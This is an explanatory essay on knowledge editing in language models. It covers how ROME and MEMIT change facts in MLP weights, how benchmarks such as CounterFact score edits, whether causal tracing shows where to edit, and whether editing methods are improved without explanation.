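# Why knowledge editing works or fails in language models, and what is risked by improving it without an explanation

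## How a single fact is changed in a language model's weights

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its behaviour, including which facts it can reproduce, depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Some of those facts go out of date or were wrong from the start. Because retraining a large model is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to change a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject and otherwise behaves as before.

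Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object. Many experiments deliberately insert falsehoods, which makes the test cleaner. If a model begins to place the Space Needle in Paris, the edit must be the cause.

### One prompt on its way through the model

A language model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". The model then represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers have run many of the editing experiments on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

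GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a model that passes vectors through a stack of similar layers, and it has 48 of them. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A position has access only to itself and the tokens before it, so attention can bring something that an earlier layer computed at "le" to "downtown", but not the reverse. Several attention heads, each with its own weights, do this in parallel. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately.

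Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The additive layout makes small edits feasible, because whatever an MLP layer adds at "le" stays in the sum, where later layers can use it. Changing what one early layer adds can therefore change the model's answer.

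### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In GPT-2 XL the first matrix expands the vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, the function suppresses the negative ones, and the second matrix brings the result back to 1,600. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a lookup. Leaving out small constant terms, they write the layer as

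FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a "key", a pattern that the input x may match more or less well. The strength of the match determines how much of the corresponding row of V, the "value", goes into the output.

To test this reading, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model, drew 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and collected the training texts that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and another in layer 16 to texts about television shows. The evidence on the values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring token matched the actual next word of its key's top example in at most about 3.5 per cent of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but too rare to predict the next word reliably. A typical input also activated hundreds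 of keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of examples the layer's top-scoring token differed from that of every individual value, so one should not expect to find a single value that stores "Seattle".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), also describes a memory, but it treats the whole second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, a model that dates from the 1970s. The key k is the entire vector of 6,400 activations that enters W, and the value v = Wk is the vector of 1,600 numbers that comes out. "Key" here means an activation vector rather than a row of the first matrix, and the editing literature uses the word in this sense. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes the activations as the keys. A matrix can hold many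 key-value pairs if the keys point in sufficiently different directions. If two keys are similar, their outputs are tied together whatever W is, because multiplication by a matrix is linear.

### From the subject to the answer

If MLP layers are memories, we still need to explain how "Seattle" gets from a memory to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Each model was tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. The main method was to cut connections inside the model and see what stopped working.

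In the resulting account, the model recalls a fact in two main stages. First, the early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token, here "le", with many kinds of information about the subject. When the researchers read that vector as a list of the tokens it most strongly promotes, close to half of the top 50 in the intermediate and upper layers were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30 per cent. In the second stage, information about the relation ("is in downtown") reaches the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability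 of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

The account fits most facts but not all. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found that an attention layer ranked the correct answer first in 68.2 per cent of the prompts, so almost a third had no visible extraction step. Their results also depend on translating internal vectors into vocabulary, which is only approximate in the early layers. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events, the link from subject to answer appeared in an attention head's weights, so some facts may be stored at least partly outside the MLP layers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks the second stage down further. Some heads attend mostly to the subject, others mostly to the relation, and mixed heads attend to both. The sum of their contributions produces the answer.

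The subject's last token, in the early layers, is a good place for an editing method to insert a new fact, because attention in later layers carries information from there to the position where the model produces its answer. This holds whether or not the original fact came from the weight matrix that the method changes.

### ROME in three steps

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 in GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, an experiment in which they garbled the subject in the input and looked for the internal states that restored the right answer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key, a value and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

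ROME finds the **key** by running the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and recording the vector that enters W at "le". The words before the subject shift this vector slightly, so ROME averages it over several short random openings. Removing the averaging lowered the combined score on the ROME paper's benchmark modestly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

Nobody knows how to write down the vector that stands for "is in Paris", so ROME searches for one, called the value. It replaces the layer's output at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", with a trial vector z and runs the rest of the model. It then adjusts z by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces an error measure. The error has two terms. One falls as the probability of "Paris" after the prompt rises. The other penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark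 does not turn into something else. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the result is the value v. No weight has changed yet. The vector v has to make the rest of the model produce "Paris", but it need not resemble the vector that produced "Seattle" or the vectors of real Parisian landmarks.

**The change to the matrix.** Collect the keys that the layer already handles as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while mapping the new key exactly to the new value:

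minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

The solution is a single formula:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) and C = KKᵀ

If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, minimising under the constraint with Lagrange multipliers gives (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ for some unknown vector L. Multiplying by the inverse of C isolates the change in W, and the constraint W′k = v determines L. Under the same assumption, fitting the old values is equivalent to changing the old outputs as little as possible, which is how *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the objective. ROME's change is therefore the smallest as measured by the outputs for the old keys, not by the weights.

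The vector v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. Multiplying a column of 1,600 numbers by a row of 6,400 produces a full matrix of about ten million entries, so a "rank-one" edit can change every number in W. But for any other key q, the edit changes the output by L times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the output can only move along L, by an amount that depends on q.

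The matrix C records which directions the layer's keys usually occupy. It is their uncentred covariance, up to a constant factor that cancels in the formula. Nobody can recover the keys the layer handled during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The inverse of C turns the edit away from directions common in ordinary text and towards rarer ones. How well this protection works therefore depends on how closely the Wikipedia sample resembles the text the model later processes.

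### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the keys and values have two entries each instead of thousands, and let both C and W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 2). At present it produces (1, 0), so the gap is L = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2); the denominator is 1. The formula gives the new matrix

W′ = [0 0; 2 1]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended, and it leaves the key (0, 1), which has nothing in common with k, where it was.

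The edit also changes the output for keys that are similar to k but belong to other subjects. For example, the old matrix sent the key q = (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.6), but the new one sends it to (0, 2.2). Because q's overlap with k is 0.8, its output shifts by 0.8 times the gap, which brings it close to the value meant for k alone. In the same way, the stored location of a neighbouring landmark would shift towards Paris if its key resembled that of the Space Needle.

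Choosing C = I treats all directions as equally common. Suppose instead that the layer handles q very often, so that K contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and q = (0.8, 0.6) nine times. With the resulting C, the formula still sends k exactly to (0, 2) but moves q only to about (0.61, 0.98). The rare key (0, 1), which the first edit did not move, now goes to about (1.02, −1.04). Over all eleven stored keys, the sum of squared movements drops from 33.8 to about 11.8. The covariance matrix thus reduces the total damage but shifts some of it to inputs that are rare in the sample.

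### MEMIT and the other families of editors

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented its successor, MEMIT, which writes thousands in one batch. Where ROME requires the new key to produce its value exactly, MEMIT minimises the sum of squared errors over old and new pairs together, with a setting that weights the old against the new. It also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT first searches for the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. The first edit covers a sixth of the distance to that vector, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. The keys are recomputed after each step because every edit changes the input to the layers above. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in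 96.7 per cent of cases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, reached 21.0 per cent, below the unedited model's 26.4 per cent. For a single edit in a single layer, the two methods perform about equally. In a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which used a stabilised version of ROME, both had a combined score of 92.34 on GPT-J.

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which first pick a place in the model and then compute a change to the weights there. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main methods in this family share one objective, with one coefficient on the new pairs and another on the old pairs. The objective gives ROME as the coefficient on the new pairs goes to infinity, and AlphaEdit as the coefficient on the old pairs does. AlphaEdit is a later method that confines the change to directions the old keys do not use. The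 balance between the two coefficients matters most in sequential editing, where edits are made one after another and their side effects can accumulate until the model breaks down.

Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, survey the alternatives:

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement, sometimes with a cap on how far any weight may move.
- Hypernetworks, of which MEND is the best-known example, are additional networks that learn in advance to turn a new fact into a weight change.
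- External-memory methods such as SERAC leave the model alone, store the edits beside it and use a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them.
- In-context editing, as in the method IKE, puts the new fact and some demonstrations into the prompt.

External memory and in-context editing leave the model's weights unchanged, so they do not depend on where the model stores the fact. Fine-tuning and hypernetworks change the weights, but they can do so without a theory of what those weights store.

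### How researchers score an edit

The standard benchmark for counterfactual edits is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built alongside ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which are used to test the edit in three ways. One edit changes Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine.

An edit that changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine has *efficacy* if the model then gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics" after the prompt "Pierre Curie's area of work is". *Generalisation* is measured in the same way, using prompts that word the question differently. *Locality*, which many papers call specificity, is measured on subjects for which the old answer is true and should remain. Robert Millikan was also a physicist, so the model must still give "physics" a higher probability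 than "medicine" for him. In the text samples in the ROME paper, GPT-2 XL described Millikan as an astronomer before the edit. After MEND edited Curie, the model placed Millikan in medicine too. After ROME edited Curie, the model kept Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, and credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine.

Over 7,500 such records the scores for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were as follows.

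| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The first row gives the baseline. The unedited model already prefers the false answer in about a fifth of cases and passes the locality test in only 78.1 per cent. The methods differ little in efficacy. ROME stood out in 2022 because it did well on both of the other tests, whereas plain fine-tuning changed neighbouring facts and capped fine-tuning failed on paraphrases. Papers often combine the three figures in their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low, and add a measure of fluency that drops when the model starts to repeat itself.

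These scores compare two probabilities and do not require the new answer to be the model's first choice. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a graded version of efficacy called the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability of "medicine" from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, since it rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8.

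The other common dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions and answers whose facts are mostly correct. Here the new answer does have to be the model's most probable one. The locality test is weak because it uses one unrelated fact drawn at random, and editing a fact about Pierre Curie is unlikely to change the answer to a question about a river. For GPT-2 XL, all the editors that Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent on this test, against 24.2 for the unedited model, and they call the test insensitive to damage.

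CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are a harder test, but they also detect only changes in the answers to the listed prompts. Hsueh and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London. Afterwards, the model may be more likely to produce words such as "Big Ben" whenever the Louvre is mentioned, and the neighbourhood prompts would not detect this. The three tests also do not cover the fact in reverse. ROME attaches the new value to a key that arises when the model processes "Space Needle". A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" never produces that key, so changing both directions takes two edits.

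## The argument that editing methods are improved without explanation

Since 2022, researchers have published many editors that score higher than ROME and MEMIT, often by repairing a single failure. Some researchers complain that few of these repairs rest on an explanation of the failure. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote that research on editing had concentrated on outcomes, "lacking a deeper understanding of the underlying mechanisms of these methods" and of why they so often fail. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asks the field to reconsider the basis of model editing before developing it any further.

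### What makes an improvement ad hoc

An ad hoc improvement is a change to a method that removes an observed failure, is not based on an explanation of what caused the failure, and leads to no new predictions.

The term comes from the philosophy of science, where it describes hypotheses. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that an observation can refute it. He therefore condemned saving a refuted theory with an extra assumption that covers only the awkward result. For example, someone who believes that bread nourishes, and then learns of harmful bread in one region of France, can save the belief by exempting that region. The exemption doesn't help them predict whether bread elsewhere will be harmful.

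Imre Lakatos revised Popper's view and was more forgiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how he judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. It is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It degenerates if they only account for facts already known. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and postulated another planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

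Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, considers how well a hypothesis coheres with the theory around it, because a successful prediction does not settle whether the hypothesis is ad hoc. He points out that astronomers seem never to have regarded the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet. Physicists did call the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction ad hoc, although this assumption that objects shrink in the direction of their motion through the ether had a testable consequence, which an experiment later refuted. The definition above includes both coherence and prediction. It is lenient, because a change is not ad hoc if it either follows from an account of the cause or predicts something new.

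*The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* notes that philosophers have written little about ad hoc solutions other than hypotheses. An editing method is one of these, since it cannot be true or false, but the definition still applies if we consider the method together with the reason its designers give for it. Suppose an editor breaks a model after 1,000 edits, and the model survives once a researcher caps the size of each weight change. The cap is ad hoc if it was a guess. If the researcher had found that the model breaks once the total change to a matrix passes a certain size, the same cap would follow from that finding, which also predicts that a few very large edits will do the same damage as 1,000 small ones.

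Ordinary engineering by trial also proceeds without a theory, but good trials reveal patterns that others can apply to new cases. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. While tuning it, they noticed that smaller batches of edits generally did better with a higher learning rate, which means larger training steps. Anyone can test that rule on an untried batch size without a theory of where a model stores its facts.

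### The argument in outline

The critics rarely spell their argument out in full. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Researchers choose and refine editing methods by benchmark score.
2. A score can rise for reasons other than the one the designers give for the method.
3. Without an account of the cause, nobody can predict failures outside the benchmark, and a repair may only move a failure somewhere else.
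4. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, can supply such an account.

The argument could support a weak conclusion, that researchers should limit their claims about edits to what they have tested, or a strong one, that they should explain why editing works or fails before developing new methods.

### MEMIT and its successors

The methods that followed MEMIT show how researchers refine an editor. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K₀ the old keys, and Δ the change to the matrix W. MEMIT's objective is then

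minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

Here λ is the weight on the old facts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

Most of the best-known successors keep this core and restrict Δ in some further way.

| Method | What it adds | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| PMET (2023) | Searches for separate target vectors for attention and the MLP, and writes only the MLP's into the weights | Target vectors that also carry attention's contribution |
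| RECT (2024) | Keeps the entries of Δ that are largest relative to the weights they change, and sets the rest to zero | Loss of general abilities |
| EMMET (2024) | Requires every new key in a batch to produce its value exactly | ROME could require this for only one fact at a time |
| PRUNE (2024) | Shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated Δ, the factors by which it stretches vectors | Decline over many successive edits |
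| AlphaEdit (2024) | Requires Δ to leave the outputs for a sample of old keys almost unchanged | Loss of old facts in sequential editing |

Only EMMET and AlphaEdit constrain the minimisation itself. RECT and PRUNE trim the change after it is computed, and PMET alters the values in V₁. Later additions are even smaller. The update log of EasyEdit, a software toolkit for editing, describes the 2025 method NAMET as a "one-line modification to MEMIT" that adds noise when the method extracts its memories. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the newer methods refine the update rule or the directions it may use, but still read a vector at the subject and predict the object to its right.

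In Lakatos's terms, the hard core is the claim that an MLP matrix stores facts as key-value pairs, and the constraints form the protective belt. Having such a belt is not a fault in itself, and not every constraint is ad hoc. AlphaEdit's constraint follows from algebra. If ΔK₀ is zero, the old keys K₀ still produce their old outputs after the edit adds Δ to the matrix. But the algebra covers only the outputs of one matrix, so the designers rely on benchmarks to learn how the whole model will answer a question whose key is missing from the sample.

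The premise about benchmark scores fits the later refinements of editing methods better than it fits their starting point. Shi, Chen and colleagues observe in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* that most methods edit low layers because studies of factual recall pointed to those layers. Interpretability research therefore suggested where to edit, although Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

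### Rankings that change with the measure

Hsueh and colleagues complain that different studies measure the side effects of editing with inconsistent metrics. Pohl and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They compared MEMIT and LoRA, which change what the model computes with its weights, with two editors that only add text to the prompt. One of these, the in-context editor, puts all the new facts before the question; the other, the context retriever, selects the four facts closest to the question. The researchers drew 2,048 examples from each of four datasets, edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and scored the results in up to three ways:

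- *Multiple choice* is CounterFact's own comparison of the new answer's probability with the old one's.
- *Argmax* gives the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first.
- *Generation* checks whether the new answer appears anywhere in the 20 tokens the model writes.

For CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of 16, the scores in per cent were as follows.

| Editor | Multiple choice | Argmax | Generation |
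|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Context retriever | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| In-context | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| None | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under multiple choice, third under generation and last under argmax. It ranks the same on GPT-2 XL. The rankings probably differ partly because an edit can pass the multiple-choice test by making the old answer less probable, regardless of which word is then most probable.

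Scoring generated text also has faults, because the text can contain the expected word without giving it as the answer. One prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then added that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. After checking 200 answers by hand, the researchers concluded that such false matches increase once the text exceeds about 30 tokens.

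The number of simultaneous edits also affected the ranking. Pohl and colleagues repeated the comparison with batches of 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048 edits. On small batches the two prompt-based editors beat MEMIT, especially on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two datasets that test whether an edit carries over to related facts. MEMIT retained more of its performance as the batches grew. The in-context editor's performance on zsRE and CounterFact fell sharply above 64 edits, because the facts no longer fitted into the model's context window. MEMIT also did the least damage on general language tests, while LoRA, which the researchers had tuned for batches of 16, did the most. When LoRA made more than one edit at a time, perplexity on one of those tests, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached the millions for GPT-J and the billions for GPT-2 XL.

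Pohl and colleagues call this work preliminary, since it covers a few editors and two small models. It shows that the claim "MEMIT is the better editor" is incomplete without a metric and a batch size. Showing that MEMIT succeeds for a reason other than the one its designers gave would require a direct test of their explanation, such as the negated questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*.

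### Predicting a failure before it is found

A benchmark score is an average over prompts that somebody wrote down. To say how an edited model will handle other prompts, one has to know which inputs trigger the edit. Yan and colleagues give an example of such an account. They start from ROME's formula, in which an edit with key k moves the output for any other key q in proportion to

β = qᵀC⁻¹k

They call this number the whitened similarity. β has to be large enough for the model to give the new answer when q comes from another way of naming the edited subject, and small enough for it to keep the old answer when q belongs to a different subject. An edit can therefore be both robust and specific only if the model's keys separate the two groups.

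Yan and colleagues used 100 CounterFact samples to measure how similar keys in LLaMA-2 were to the original subject's key, on a scale where the original key scored 1.0. Rephrasing the subject or shuffling its tokens generally lowered the score to less than 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Yet the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlapped.

This explains why a model edited to place Slovenia in Antarctica may fail to apply the edit to "Republic of Slovenia". An obvious repair is to enlarge the new value so that weakly similar keys also retrieve "Antarctica", but the enlarged value would then interfere more with facts about other subjects, replacing a failure of generalisation with one of locality. Yan and colleagues instead trained a separate module to bring different forms of a subject's name together, with a gate that controls when the edit is applied. This raised success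 on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points. Their exact bounds are less secure than the general point because they assume that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output.

A failure may also come from something the whole family of methods shares, and another constraint on Δ may then not remove it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that PMET and AlphaEdit had near-perfect efficacy, but under specially written prompts, models edited with them returned to the old answer in over 70 per cent of cases. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge without changing it, and that related methods may have the same limit.

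### Whether interpretability can supply the account

Researchers have begun to design editing methods by studying edited models. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared successful and failed edits and measured how much different parts of the model contributed to the answer. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers mainly promoted the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. They used these findings to build MEGA, an editing method that steers the model's activations and performed well on two datasets with GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B.

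MEGA meets one condition for not being ad hoc, because its design follows from an account of what successful edits do. But its benchmark scores support that account no better than ROME's scores supported the theory behind ROME. A stronger test would be to use the account to predict which edits MEGA will fail on. Studies do not yet usually combine explanation and design in this way. *COMPKE* (2025), for example, lists research on the mechanisms of editing and research on its effectiveness as separate directions.

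### What follows from the premises

The weak conclusion does not depend on interpretability. If a benchmark score can rise for reasons the benchmark's designers did not intend, and if failures outside the benchmark are unpredictable, then researchers should claim only that an editor changed specific answers to specific prompts, in a specific model, after a given number of edits, and not that the model's knowledge is now up to date. Someone who thinks nobody will ever explain how these models work has even more reason to accept this conclusion.

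The strong conclusion also assumes that explanations are attainable and that waiting for them does less harm than building methods without them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to this conclusion for language models in general in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, arguing that further advances must come through a deeper understanding of internal mechanisms. Hsueh and colleagues ask for better understanding and better methods without putting either first.

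### Engineering before theory

One argument for improving editing methods without an explanation is that researchers need working methods before they have anything to explain. People built steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. The history of AI offers a closer parallel. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recall an old division between "neats", who want tidy theories, and "scruffies", who build what works. Early neural network researchers were the scruffies. If Meng and colleagues had waited for a full theory of factual recall, there would have been no ROME-edited models to study, and nobody would have found the failures that critics now cite.

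Lakatos's account also supports this objection. The Copernican theory implied that the nearest stars would appear to shift over the year, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Astronomers did not abandon the theory in the meantime, and Lakatos thought it reasonable to keep working on a theory despite unexplained failures of this sort.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, although they are discussing the design of model architectures. They call trial and error "an inefficient, opaque process where success may not scale or transfer to ...". As an example of the alternative, they cite research on induction heads, which proposed a mechanism for how transformers learn from examples in the prompt and influenced the design of Mamba, a different architecture. The reply shows that explanation can save effort, but not that it has to come first,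 so the strong conclusion fails as a general rule about the order of research.

### Understanding a model without being able to change it

Another doubt is whether knowing how a model works helps anyone alter it. Hase and colleagues' result on causal tracing supports this doubt, as does AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than methods based on interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench and concede that many lines of interpretability research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over simpler alternatives.

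Their remedy is to judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability, and grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. Any resulting method should have to compete with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning.

Orgad and colleagues count ROME and AlphaEdit among the successes because they are specific methods with tested benefits that grew out of the key-value view of MLP layers. If they are right, the claim that researchers improve editing methods without explanation is too broad. But this classification shows only where the designers got their idea, not whether the idea is why the methods work. Orgad and colleagues' stricter criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, is relevant to that question. An explanation meets it if intervening on the components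 it identifies changes the target behaviour as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

### The case against reverse-engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability's aim of tracing a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. They regard large models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they argue, a much simpler model might have sufficed. Condensing also discards the exceptions, where many of the risks lie.

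Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing attempts to explain models. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an input matter to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one pattern until researchers tried another dataset. Researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in a single task, and these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and say this has already made models more honest and harder to attack.

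Some researchers accept much of this criticism and look for larger units. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied models whose MLP layers consist of many small blocks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. They compared the experts active when a model answered a question correctly in some languages with those active when it answered the same question wrongly in others. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts made the model fail on over 40 per cent of the questions. This localisation is coarse but has a measurable effect, though the model still answered many of the questions, which suggests that such models store facts redundantly.

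Explaining an edit is also a narrower problem than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. With a method like ROME, a researcher knows exactly which matrix changed and by how much, and can run the same prompt before and after the edit, so the task is to explain the difference between the two runs. Their point about exceptions still applies, because many of the failures that matter in editing are exceptions. An explanation that fits most edits but misses "Republic of Slovenia" would not give critics the warning they want.

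## Whether causal tracing shows where to edit

ROME edits a single layer, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing, an experiment that measures how much each internal state of a model contributes to a correct answer. If tracing reveals where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Meng and colleagues found that this held on average, but when Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts, they found almost no relation.

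### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs a model on the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The restored run also starts from the noisy subject, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the vector from the clean run and let the later layers compute as usual. The effect of that vector is

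effect = P(right answer, corrupted run with the vector restored) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

In a GPT-J example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.401, the effect would be 0.4, or about 43 per cent of the probability that the noise removed. Hase and colleagues use this fraction so that they can compare effects across facts.

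A vector in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect from restoring it shows only that the information has arrived by that layer. To find out which part of the model supplied the information, Meng and colleagues also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and assigned the result to the middle of the window, which makes the location less precise. The windows are also cut short at the edge of the model, which distorts the results there. Hase and colleagues point out that the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, so wide windows favour layer 5 over the layers below it.

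### From traces to an edit layer

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27 per cent by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring a window of MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring a window of attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

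A further test supported the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a vector as before but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors higher up kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. A clean vector low in the model seems to help only if the MLP layers above can process it.

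Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts while the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well. To test their account, they applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to where the traces peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. For GPT-J, they chose layer 6 as ROME's default based on the averaged traces.

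Some individual traces differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and the model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame".

### Comparing facts one at a time

The layer where traces peak on average can match the layer where edits work best on average, even if a fact's trace gives no information about where to edit that fact. Suppose layer 6 were the best place to edit every fact, including those whose traces peak at layer 20. The averages would still match as long as most traces peaked near layer 6. A better test of whether traces help an editor is whether facts with a strong trace at some layer are easier to edit there than facts with a weak one.

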